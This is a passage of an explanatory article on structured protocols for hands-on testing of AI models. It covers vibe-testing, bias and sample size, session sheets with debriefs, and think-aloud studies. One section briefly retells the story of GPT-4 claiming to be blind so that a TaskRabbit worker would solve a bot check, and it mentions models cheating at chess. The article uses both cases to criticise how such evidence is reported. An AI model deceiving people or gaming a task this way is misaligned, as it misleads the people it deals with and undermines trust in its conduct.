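# Structured protocols for turning hands-on testing of AI models into systematic evidence

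## Why hands-on testing misleads and what a protocol can fix

Hands-on testing of an AI model means judging it by using it directly on tasks the tester chooses. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which answer written prompts with text and can often operate software tools. The usual alternative is a benchmark, which gives every model the same set of tasks and uses a rule to compute a numerical score. Hands-on testing gives up that uniformity so that the tasks can resemble the tester's own work.

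People call informal hands-on testing vibe-testing. Someone tries a few of their own prompts, reads the replies and judges them by their own standards, usually without writing much down. A protocol is a written procedure that specifies how testers will run their tests, what they will record and what they will count as a result. Human-computer interaction, qualitative social research and software testing all have such procedures, many of them older than language models. Protocols take time, so a team that adopts one should know what it will gain from it.

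### How people vibe-test

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Almost all were technical people, and 47% called themselves AI or machine-learning experts. Of the 51, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. When asked whether they had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested, 86% of those who answered said they had.

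I would not carry either figure far beyond the sample.

The volunteers answered a public call for a study of vibe-testing, so people who already do it were more likely to take part. The question about scores covered only whether a mismatch had ever happened. The answers about method are more useful. Nearly three quarters try tasks from their own work, and 65% compare outputs from different models. But 51% improvise their prompts, only 10% keep a consistent set, and 39% run the same prompt more than once. When asked what matters most in a reply, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow.

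Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and technology news. They chose these reports for concreteness and variety, so the collection illustrates what vibe tests look like but not how common each kind is. They used language models to extract the passages in which a reviewer judged a model on a specific task, checked the results by hand, and grouped the recurring features.

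They use that grouping to define vibe-testing as evaluation by interaction in which the tester adapts both the input and the criteria for judging the output. Testers vary the type of task, the amount of real-world context, the tightness of the constraints and how much the prompt leaves unsaid. They judge the output on correctness, clarity, tone, reliability, or whether they could use it as it stands.

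This split explains many arguments about models. Two testers who disagree may have set different tasks, or set the same task but wanted different things from the answer. If neither wrote anything down, nobody can tell which. These choices can also change the result. In a coding experiment by the same researchers, tailoring the prompts to a particular kind of user often reversed which model did better.

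### What informal impressions catch

These problems don't make vibe-testing a bad habit. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 12 described starting with informal "vibe checks". One called the checks "irreplaceable", but only three could explain with any clarity what they did during one.

Sometimes hands-on impressions are right when the formal tests are wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, which runs on its Claude models. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Users complained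 that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, and they were correct. Code review, automated tests and the staff's own use had all missed the fault, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

The same episode shows that users' impressions establish little on their own. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback. The fault was in the software around the model, so a user who noticed the forgetfulness and blamed a worse model would have been wrong about the cause.

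Suppose a six-person team writes briefing notes with model A and must decide whether to replace it with model B. One tester has tried B and thinks it drops earlier instructions in long conversations. The other five want to know whether to believe this.

### Selection, expectation and small samples

Selection bias comes from which prompts, outputs or testers people choose or report. Even careful experimenters run into it. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to work on, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one (METR, 2026). In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks.

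METR estimated that AI cut working time by 4% among newly recruited developers, with a confidence interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers this result unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Randomising the listed tasks could not correct for those left off the list.

Informal testers can choose which prompts to run and which outputs to report. Goedecke's *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* describes people who try the same favorite questions on each new model, usually ones that other models get wrong. These questions test whether a new model can do what older models failed at, which may have little to do with anyone's work. A protocol can commit testers to a set of prompts and require them to report every output, but they will still miss any task that nobody thought to include.

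Expectation bias comes from what the tester already believes about the model. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, every participant talked to the same chatbot. Those who believed they were talking to a human rated the quality of its support at 7.12 on average, while those who knew it was an AI rated it at 6.34. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), raters could not tell unlabeled human and AI writing apart, but they strongly preferred text labeled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

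There is evidence on the other side. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants did a computer pointing task with what they wrongly believed was AI support. They expected to perform better with it, but their ratings after the task did not differ from those they gave without it. (In their comments, most still reported noticing the non-existent help, and some called the pointer smoother or faster.)

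One plausible reconciliation is that a person moving a pointer gets immediate feedback from the task, whereas a person judging advice or prose has much less to check an expectation against. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) links placebo effects to settings in which quality is subjective or hard to validate, and adds that developers' own labels, such as "pro" and "mini", signal differences in performance before anyone types a prompt. Judging briefing notes is largely subjective. Still, "human or AI" is a starker contrast than "model A or model B", so the size of the effect in these experiments shouldn't be assumed to hold for comparisons between models. A protocol can hide the models' names from the judge, though other clues to their identity may remain.

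Small samples mislead even a tester with no preferences, because the same model can succeed and fail at the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this with coding agents, which are models run in software that lets them use tools and work through a task in steps. They gave each agent the same 500 programming tasks ten times. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five.

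On about 37% of the tasks, the difference between the last two figures, the agent succeeded in some of its five attempts and failed in others. Someone who tried one of those tasks only once could have concluded that the agent was capable or incapable, depending on luck. A stronger agent was more consistent, but its results still varied on 27% of the tasks. Turning the models' randomness setting down to zero did not make the results repeatable.

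Telling two systems apart takes more runs than most people would guess. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting a model upgrade on one coding task took about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart took roughly 39 to 113. Those counts apply only to that task and the differences observed on it; a larger difference would take fewer runs to detect. The invented team has far fewer runs to compare. Suppose A and B each drop an instruction in one out of five long conversations. A tester who holds a single conversation with each would still see B fail and A succeed 16% of the time.

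### Can it happen, how often, and is the other model better?

"B drops instructions" could mean that B can drop them, that it often does, or that it does so more than A. People switch between these claims without noticing, but evidence for one may not support another.

One complete transcript may be enough to show that a behaviour can occur, so long as it includes what the tester did. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute review evidence that AI models covertly pursue goals of their own, including a much-repeated story that often lacks this information. In the story, GPT-4 tries to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out, and pretends to be blind so that the worker will agree. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing on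 the model's behalf. No one has published the prompts and transcript, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher hinted.

For some decisions, a team only needs to know that a failure can happen. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that a single wrong word can negate an entire clinical report, and a team in that position might reject a model over one confirmed failure. Summerfield and colleagues want replication even when the worry is a worst case, since one strange output may reflect random variation. That seems right for anyone predicting what a model will do next, but a confirmed failure still shows what the model can do, even if later tests don't reproduce it.

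To say how often a behaviour occurs, a tester needs to know how many times it could have occurred, over a stated range of tasks. Summerfield and colleagues draw this lesson from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her observers recorded such feats without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The field's confidence collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

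A frequency also depends on the rule for counting. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of models cheating at chess because its definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, some of which may just have been bad. The invented team will have the same problem with dropped instructions. If B shortens a note because the user later asked for brevity, the team will have to decide whether B dropped the original length limit or followed the newer request.

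To show that model A is better than model B, testers need results from both. A reliable failure rate for B is not enough, because A may fail just as often in conversations that nobody examined. The testers have to give both models the same tasks under the same conditions, judge the replies by the same standards, and collect enough runs to distinguish a difference between the models from the variation between runs.

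They also have to say what they compared. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports that the ranking of the coding agents reversed when the researchers changed the underlying model, so which agent was better depended on the model it used. If the briefing-note team used A in one application and B in another that trimmed long conversations to save money, the team could blame B for missing details that the application had removed.

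### Why the same transcripts cannot suggest a claim and test it

Exploratory testing looks for hypotheses, while confirmatory testing uses fresh data to check a hypothesis that the testers fixed beforehand. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) explains that in natural language processing research, patterns found during exploration supply hypotheses that a later study can test.

The first set of transcripts can't confirm the hypothesis because the hypothesis came from them. The hypothetical tester suspects B of dropping instructions because B appeared to drop some. A tester who had seen no lapses would have formed a different suspicion or stopped testing, so counting the same lapses again confirms nothing. They would be in the transcripts whether they reflected a lasting weakness in B or chance.

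Searching widely makes this worse. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) warns that anyone who searches the same data often enough for enough possible results will almost certainly find a false one. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models on twenty unrelated qualities, such as tone, length and accuracy with dates, and each comparison has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a misleading gap. The chance of at least one such gap is about 64%, and the tester will remember it and forget the comparisons that showed no difference.

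This can happen even when testers are honest. A tester who already has the transcripts open must still decide how long a "long" conversation is and whether to leave out the one with muddled instructions. Each choice can seem sensible and still push the count towards what the tester suspected. Professional researchers do this too. *Position* (2024) argues that most empirical work in machine learning is exploratory, although researchers present it as confirmatory.

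Some practitioners already separate the stages. One practitioner whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed first prompts informally to work out what to look for in the responses. He then generates a larger batch in a more structured way, with different models and settings, and asks users to rate the results. The new batch can show that his first impression was wrong, which the original outputs could not do.

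The briefing-note tester suspects that B drops instructions, and the transcripts behind that suspicion can help the team agree on what counts as a dropped instruction. To find out whether B drops instructions often, or more often than A, the team needs to run new conversations.

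## Exploratory test sessions with a charter and a written record

The briefing-note team needs a better idea of what goes wrong in long conversations before it can check its suspicion about B. So far it has only one tester's recollection. The next step is to explore more, but the team won't learn much if six people each try a few things and report back from memory.

Software testers had this problem long before language models. Scripted testers write down their steps and expected results in advance, while exploratory testers design each test as they go. Exploratory testers can therefore follow a hunch immediately, but their managers may struggle to find out what they covered. In *Session-Based Test Management*, Jonathan Bach (2000) described a way to make exploratory testers account for their work without giving them a script. He and his brother James were leading a test team for a demanding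 client, and he expected some testers to answer with the equivalent of "I tested stuff" if he simply asked what they had done that day.

### Sessions, charters and sheets

Bach organised the work into sessions. A session is about ninety minutes of testing, uninterrupted by email, meetings or phone calls, after which the tester leaves a report that someone else can review. Bach allowed the length to vary, counting 45 minutes as a short session and two hours as a long one.

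Every session has a charter, a short written mission that defines what the tester will examine. In Bach's published example, the mission is to analyse the View menu of a mapping program and report areas of potential risk. The tester chooses the steps. For the briefing-note team, "test model B" would be too vague, while "ask for a 200-word note and count the words after ten messages" is already a script. A workable charter between the two would be "draft and revise a note over a long conversation, and look for early instructions that later drafts no longer follow."

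The tester fills in a session sheet with the charter, the tester's name, the date and start time, a breakdown of how the session was spent, the names of any data files, and free-form notes. The sheet also has separate parts for bugs and issues, which testers easily mix up. Bugs are concerns about the product, while issues are questions about the testing itself, such as Bach's question about which details the mapping program should show at each zoom level. Without an answer to that question, a tester can't tell whether a missing street name is a bug.

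For the breakdown, testers estimate what share of their time they spent designing and running tests, investigating and reporting bugs, and setting up. Bach wanted to know what was interrupting the testing. If a tester reports spending half the time on testing and half on bugs, a less buggy product would have allowed about twice as much testing. The estimates are rough, and the three figures on Bach's example sheet add up to 110 percent.

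Testers also estimate how they split their time between the charter and "opportunity", meaning anything outside the charter that looked worth pursuing. Bach encouraged these detours. When a detour took up almost a whole session, the manager rewrote the charter to match what the tester had done and saved the original for another session.

That makes sense for tracking how much of a product the team has covered. It is riskier when a team is drawing conclusions about a model, because a chance discovery would look like something the tester had set out to find. A team testing models should leave the original charter on the sheet and write the new one underneath.

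### The debrief and what Bach found in use

After the session, the tester goes through the sheet with the test manager. New testers do this as soon as possible, and experienced ones may cover several sessions at once. Bach's agenda has the acronym PROOF:

- Past: what happened during the session?
- Results: what did the tester achieve?
- Obstacles: what got in the way of good testing?
- Outlook: what still needs doing?
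- Feelings: how does the tester feel about all this?

The last question lets a tester mention a doubt that isn't yet a bug report. Many impressions of language models start as doubts of this kind.

When Bach's team tried dropping the debriefs, the sheets became poor and the figures drawn from them became meaningless. Bach compared them to "rambling ransom notes or vaguely technical haiku". With nobody asking questions, testers also drifted towards whatever they found fun to test.

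Bach warned that a "silver-tongued tester" could slant the sheets and use the debrief to talk the manager into a false picture of the work, and that honest testers could distort the figures by misunderstanding the forms. The method also created a lot of work for the manager, who had to hold the debriefs and interpret a growing number of tables. If the manager has too little time, Bach suggests that senior testers debrief junior ones. A team of six with no test manager could pair up and debrief each other.

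The figures partly justified the effort of collecting them. Bach had expected about three sessions per tester per day, but two months of sheets showed about two, which suggested that something was regularly keeping testers from testing. Session counts also helped with planning. With time for 200 more sessions, 25 product areas to cover and eight new versions due, testers could give each area one session per version.

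One colleague objected that senior testers would balk at the paperwork. Bach conceded that good testing does not strictly need this structure, and recommended it for when accountability is especially important. His article is one team's account of its own method, with no comparison group.

### How exploring compares with following a script

Controlled experiments have compared exploratory with scripted testing, though none of those below isolates the effect of Bach's sheets or debriefs. In *Are Test Cases Needed?*, Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013) describe a 2007 experiment and their own repeat of it. In the original, 79 software students tested a text editor in which the researchers had planted extra faults. Each student did one 90-minute session with test cases they had written beforehand and one without. They found an average of 6.37 genuine defects with test cases and 7.04 without, a difference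 that could be due to chance. Writing the test cases had taken about another seven hours. Testing with them also led to twice as many false reports, meaning duplicates, reports nobody could understand and defects that did not exist.

In the repeat, 51 students worked without a time limit. This time scripted testing found slightly more defects on average, 6.06 against 5.47 for exploratory testing, but the difference was again within the range of chance. Scripted testing took 19.47 hours per student, including writing the scripts, and exploratory testing took 4.58 hours.

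Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, found a much larger difference between the two methods in a study of 24 practitioners and 46 students. Exploratory testers found 8.34 defects on average, compared with 1.83 for scripted testers, and the two groups did not differ significantly in false reports. But everyone had 90 minutes, and the scripted group had to write its test cases within that time, so the gap mainly reflects the testing time lost to writing. A team that already had good scripts, or planned to reuse them many times, would not spend that time in every session.

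Michael Bolton, a testing consultant and advocate of exploration, refused to claim the 2007 result as a win for exploratory testing. In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, he complained that the students were mostly novices, who would probably do about equally badly with either method, and that nobody had debriefed them about how they explored. The later experiment used practitioners, which partly addresses the first complaint, but the complaint about debriefing still stands.

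So exploration seems to be an efficient way to find defects when nobody has written scripts yet, as is the case for the briefing-note team. The experiments provide much less evidence about judging how often a model fails, because a defect in a text editor usually recurs when the tester repeats the steps, while a model's failure may not.

Many of the students in the repeat experiment felt that keeping a log interrupted their testing, and they found it hard to decide how much detail to write. Logging is easier for people testing AI models, because software can save the whole conversation and they only have to write down what it can't capture.

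### What to add for a language model

Bach's sheet has no field for the product's exact version or settings, so a sheet for testing a language model needs a line for each. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to report the exact model or tool version and the date, partly because commercial models can change while their version identifiers stay the same. It cites a check of 18 research papers that had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had shared enough for their studies to be rerun, and none of those reruns fully reproduced the original results.

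The date matters even when the model's name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude models, and at first this looked like ordinary variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The tester should also record how they accessed the model and which release of the application they used. The forgetfulness bug in Claude Code in 2026 was one of three faults that began on different dates and affected different users. People reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they used, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Programs that called the models directly were unaffected.

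"Default settings" is too vague an entry for a session record because defaults can change. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, from high to medium. The company reversed the change on April 7 after users objected. A tester who wrote "default" on March 1 and again on March 10 would have used the same entry for two different configurations. Baltes and colleagues recommend listing every value, including those left unchanged, and stating which ones the product doesn't show.

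The model also receives text that the tester may never see. One example is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application or its owner gives the model before the user types anything. Some applications also add files or project details. Baltes and colleagues note that ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot use the same underlying models, but their outputs differ substantially because Copilot adds context from the user's project.

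The sheet should also record whether memory was on, for the same reason. Some chat applications save facts from earlier conversations and supply them in later ones. If a tester complained last week that B's notes were too long, B may write shorter notes for that tester than for a colleague. The simplest approach for exploration is to turn memory off and start every conversation afresh. A team that would use memory in its daily work should test with memory on and save a copy of what the application has stored.

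The full transcript lets a colleague check the tester's account against the whole conversation, including later messages that an excerpt would leave out. Replies vary from run to run, so nobody can count on recreating the conversation later. If the model searched the web or opened files, the record should include each step and its result, because a bad search can produce a bad note.

Retries are the easiest thing to leave out of the record. Most chat applications let a user regenerate a reply with one click, and few people think of that as a new test. Suppose a model breaks an instruction in 20% of its replies, independently each time. A tester who generates three replies will report a failure 49% of the time if they report only the worst reply, and less than 1% of the time if they report only the best. Some researchers rule out retries. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of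 default public-interface LLM responses*, a study of chatbots' answers to patients' questions, scored only the first response to each question, 110 in all. Exploratory testers have good reason to retry, since a second reply may show whether a lapse was a fluke, but they need to count every attempt and save every reply.

Before the first prompt, the tester should write down what they expect to happen. This gives the debriefer something to compare with the results, though it won't remove the expectation. If a tester predicted trouble and then reports it, they may be right, but the debriefer knows to read those transcripts closely. Bach let testers write up work they had done outside a session, which is fair to the testers. A model tester who does this should mark the sheet as retrospective and leave the expectation blank, because nobody can fill it in honestly afterwards.

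The tester should list every conversation, including those in which nothing went wrong. Bach's sheet has a section for bugs but none for things that worked, because a confirmed bug in ordinary software needs fixing however often the program works correctly. With a model, two lapses in five conversations call for a different response than two in fifty.

### One completed sheet

In the invented example, each of the six testers does one session with A and one with B, and holds five conversations in each. Three testers begin with A and three with B. The 12 sessions produce 60 conversations, 30 per model, and 24 failure notes. The invented sheet below is for the fourth session, by the tester who first suspected B. A "turn" is one message from the tester and the model's reply.

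| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | 4 of 12 |
| People | Tester 1; debrief by Tester 5 |
| Charter | Draft and revise a briefing note over a long conversation. Look for early instructions that later drafts no longer follow. |
| Expectation, written at 9:55 | B will break an early instruction in at least three of the five conversations. Word limits will go first. |
| Date and time | November 10, 2026, 10:00 to 11:45 |
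| Model and access | Model B, version b-2026-09-14, in the supplier's web application, release 5.3 |
| Settings | Reasoning effort medium (default). Web search off. Application hides the randomness setting. |
| System prompt | Team's briefing-note instructions, version 3. Same text as for A. |
| Memory and context | Memory off. New conversation each time, with one source document attached. Unknown whether the application trims long conversations. |
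| Conversation 1, flood insurance | 12 turns. B kept all three early instructions. Success. |
| Conversation 2, bus fares | 13 turns. Turn 1 set a limit of 200 words. The draft at turn 11 had 318. Failure note 1. |
| Conversation 3, school meals | 11 turns. B kept every instruction, including a ban on bullet points. Success. |
| Conversation 4, hospital parking | 12 turns. Turn 2 told B not to name individual hospitals. The draft at turn 10 named two. Failure note 2. |
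| Conversation 5, rural broadband | 12 turns. Turn 1 set a limit of 200 words. Turn 8 asked for more detail on costs, and the next draft had 260. Unclear. |
| Retries | Two, both of the turn-10 reply in conversation 4. Neither named a hospital. No restarts or deleted conversations. |
| Transcripts | S04-1 to S04-5, plus both retries |
| Time | Testing 70%, investigating 20%, setting up 10%. On charter 90%, on opportunity 10%. |
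| Opportunity | Checked two figures in conversation 1 against the source. Both correct. |
| Issues | Does a request for more detail cancel an earlier word limit? |
| Debrief: past | Finished all five conversations. Chose each topic just before starting it. |
| Debrief: results | Two clear lapses and one unclear case. Expected at least three. |
| Debrief: obstacles | Counting words by hand was slow. |
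| Debrief: outlook | Same charter with A in session 10. Team to settle the word-limit question first. |
| Debrief: feelings | Still trusts B less than A. Pushed harder in conversation 4 because conversation 3 had gone well. |

Working from memory, this tester might have told the others that B had failed again, three times out of five. The sheet shows that the third failure depends on whether a request for more detail cancels the word limit, which is still unsettled. If it does, the tester's prediction was wrong. Someone who already distrusts B has a reason to decide that it doesn't, so it's better for the whole team to settle the rule, ideally without seeing which model wrote the draft.

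Conversation 4 would also sound worse in a retelling than it was. B named two hospitals against instructions, and the note recording that failure should stay. But B left the names out of two more replies to the same message, so it doesn't make this mistake every time.

The retry count still relies on the tester's honesty. The person holding the debrief can check it against the application's conversation history, if there is one. They should also read at least the transcripts behind the failure notes, because a persuasive tester will find it harder to convince a colleague of a wrong conclusion if the colleague has read the transcript and not just a summary.

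Better records can't make the two models' sessions comparable, though. Tester 1 knew which model was B, picked each topic on the spot, and reported treating one success as a reason to push harder. If the same person pushes A less hard in session 10, the comparison will be unfair even if both sheets are accurate. The team also can't divide 24 failure notes by 60 conversations to get a failure rate, because one conversation can produce several notes and the testers were deliberately looking for failures. Once the team has sorted the notes into categories, it can use them to decide which kinds of failure to look for in the new conversations, with prompts it fixes beforehand.

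## Think-aloud sessions with people using a model

A transcript contains the tester's input and the model's output, but not what the tester noticed. For *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched a developer who needed a link to some documentation. The AI agent had already supplied it, but the reply was so wordy that the developer missed the link and searched the web instead. Someone reading only the transcript would probably have counted that reply as a success.

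In a think-aloud session, a participant says what they are thinking while they use the model, and a researcher watches and records. Usability researchers have used this method since the early 1980s. The briefing-note team could use these sessions to find out whether people notice right away when the model drops an instruction.

### Saying a thought and explaining it

The usual instructions for these sessions rest on a theory of memory from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They held that people can directly report only what they are attending to, which they keep in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate result 315, because they have to remember it while they work out the rest, but they can't report how they know that 3 plus 4 makes 7, because the answer just comes to mind. With practice,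 steps in longer tasks also become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert's commentary may have large gaps.

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbal report. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they describe thoughts that aren't yet in words, such as the layout of a page. This may slow them down but shouldn't change what they do next. Level 3 covers reports that take extra thinking, such as giving reasons or mentioning only thoughts of a certain kind. Researchers who strictly follow the theory use the term "thinking aloud" only for Levels 1 and 2.

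Asking participants for reasons changes their behaviour. If a researcher asks why they accepted a draft, they look for a justification and then keep it in mind as they continue working. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Gagné and Smith (1962) with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs. People who had to give a reason for each move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and later did better on a harder one. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey (1971), people who gave their reasons silently improved as much as those who spoke, so the benefit seems to have come from the reasoning rather than the talking.

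Thinking aloud can distort a test of a model, because a participant who has to justify trusting a figure may check it. The researcher then sees a more careful user than the model would normally have.

### Does thinking aloud change performance?

If the theory is right, thinking aloud without explaining should slow people down and have little other effect. In one early test that Ericsson and Simon report, Karpf (1973) had 40 people think aloud while they worked on a series of problems and 20 people work silently. The groups did not differ reliably in how many problems they solved, but the people who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

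*Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) summarises a meta-analysis of the research by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011). Across 47 studies with 1,995 participants, thinking aloud made people slower but did not otherwise affect their performance. In 27 studies where participants also had to explain themselves, verbalising accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis, but a later study, *Tell Us What You Really Think*, also found that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a reasoning test among 201 people, either in person or online.

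*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of this research, warns that the effect may still depend on the task. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment in which people thinking aloud solved fewer spatial problems than people working silently. In their own experiment, 32 people tried to break four-digit codes, often with interruptions every 15 to 25 seconds. Those who thought aloud took longer to respond to the interruptions, and the effect of thinking aloud on how many codes they broke varied with the type of interruption but not with time limits. An AI agent that keeps asking for permission interrupts its user in a similar way, so thinking aloud may distort sessions with agents more than sessions with a simple chatbot.

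The most consistent finding is that thinking aloud slows people down. In ten studies, MeasuringU, a user-research firm, randomly assigned a total of 423 people to do a website task with or without thinking aloud. Thinking aloud added about 20% to the time and doubled the dropout rate. The dropouts may therefore create selection bias, leaving people who are unusually comfortable thinking aloud.

Participants have mixed feelings about the method. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 people to think aloud while spending half an hour learning about gut health online. Afterwards, eight said that talking had divided their attention, seven that it had taken up time, and five that it had helped them focus. There was no silent group, so these figures show only how participants believed talking had affected them.

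### When people misreport their reasons

Such beliefs may be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't say what caused their own judgements. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

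People also blamed influences that seemed to have had no effect. Students who watched a film with a power saw running in the hall outside rated it no lower than students who watched in quiet, but 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. They conceded that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that their studies did not show that people could never report accurately.

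*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stockings case. On this view, the shoppers were wrong about what caused their decision, but this does not show that they were wrong about the process of deciding.

Newer evidence also suggests that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between these answers and the weights the researchers inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, so they were probably not just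 inferring their answers from what they had picked.

These results are compatible if people know how they weighed the factors they considered, but not what else swayed them. Morris and colleagues listed the nine attributes for everyone, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think about position. A participant who says "this draft is too long" is probably reporting something they noticed. A participant who says they prefer A because it is "more careful" may be wrong about why, since the model's name or the order of the drafts could have produced the preference. The briefing-note team should record such reasons as ideas to check in a blind comparison.

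### Running a session

The researcher starts by choosing tasks. Kumar and colleagues let developers pick real problems from projects they had already worked on, so the work was realistic but different for everyone. Richards, Alves de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *No Two Developers Think Alike*, gave every participant the same series of tasks, which made participants easier to compare. Real work is usually better for exploration. Kumar and colleagues also told participants to focus on solving the problem rather than assessing the AI. Other researchers should do the same, because participants who think they are grading a model may look for faults they would ignore in normal use.

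Participants then need to practise thinking aloud, since few are used to talking through their work. Hertzum and Holmegaard had theirs multiply 11 by 12, count the windows in a friend's home, name 20 animals, and take apart and reassemble a pen. *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training*, a randomised trial involving golf, supports this traditional warm-up, but participants found the training clearer when it included examples from the task itself. The briefing-note team could add a short practice conversation with a model other than A or B.

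The researcher should say very little during the task. If the participant goes quiet, "please keep talking" is enough. Asking "Why did you do that?" prompts the participant to explain, and asking "What did you think of that answer?" suggests that the answer deserves a second look. The researcher should save both questions for the interview and note when each one came up.

The recording should include the screen, the participant's voice and the full transcript, all timestamped so they can be aligned. Richards and colleagues combined each participant's speech, file activity and chat logs into a single record. The record should also include the model's version, settings and system prompt, as a session sheet should.

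The interview should follow immediately, while the participant still remembers the details. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking about particular moments, because a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to theorise about themselves. They consider volunteered information stronger evidence than a "yes" to a leading question. A participant could say yes to "Were you checking the word limit?" without having checked it. The researcher can replay a moment, ask what the participant remembers thinking, and only then ask about the word limit or the participant's reasons.

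### What is different with a language model

People using a model have to wait while it works. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the agent displayed its steps as it worked, and participants followed them live for 84% of their prompts, although they could have done something else. What participants say while watching can show what they expect the agent to do. If nothing new appears on the screen, reminding them to keep talking may only produce filler, so the researcher should let them stay quiet and mark the wait on the recording.

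Long replies are harder to handle because people usually read them silently. Reading aloud would make participants go through text they would normally skim, and reminders to talk can interrupt their reading. One of Choi and Arguello's participants was distracted from reading by wondering whether it was time to talk again. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a long pause may mean that the person is under heavy mental load or that they are doing something automatically (*Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols*). It's better to let people read in silence, use the screen recording to see how far they scrolled, and ask afterwards what they were looking for.

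Suppose that in the invented team, Tester 3 uses B while Tester 5 watches. At turn 10, B produces a 600-word draft that names a hospital, despite an instruction at turn 2 not to. Tester 3 scrolls to the end in 12 seconds, says "good, the costs are in" and moves on. In the interview, Tester 3 remembers looking only for the costs. Someone reading the transcript would see the lapse, but not that Tester 3 had missed it. If this happens often, the team will underestimate lapses in both models when it relies on impressions. B may even have a reputation for lapses only because its lapses are easier to spot than A's.

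Participants may also start talking to the model instead of the researcher. This is harmless in a typed chat, as long as the transcript separates what the participant said from what they typed. In a voice chat, the model may treat the commentary as part of the prompt. The participant then needs a way to mute the model's microphone while thinking aloud, or the team can skip the commentary and rely on the interview.

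Thinking aloud might also change the prompts people type, because someone who has just said what they want may write a fuller request than usual. The team could check this by comparing the session prompts with prompts from the same person's ordinary work, such as those in a diary of daily use.

The model or application may also change during a study. Richards and colleagues stopped collecting data when an update altered how their assistant behaved, and excluded the participant whose session it had affected.

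### Two studies of developers

Kumar and colleagues observed 19 Microsoft developers using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In sessions of about an hour, the developers worked on 33 open issues, such as bugs and requests for new features. They abandoned four for reasons unrelated to the agent and resolved 16 of the other 29. Developers who handed the agent a whole issue succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 83% for those who gave it one step at a time.

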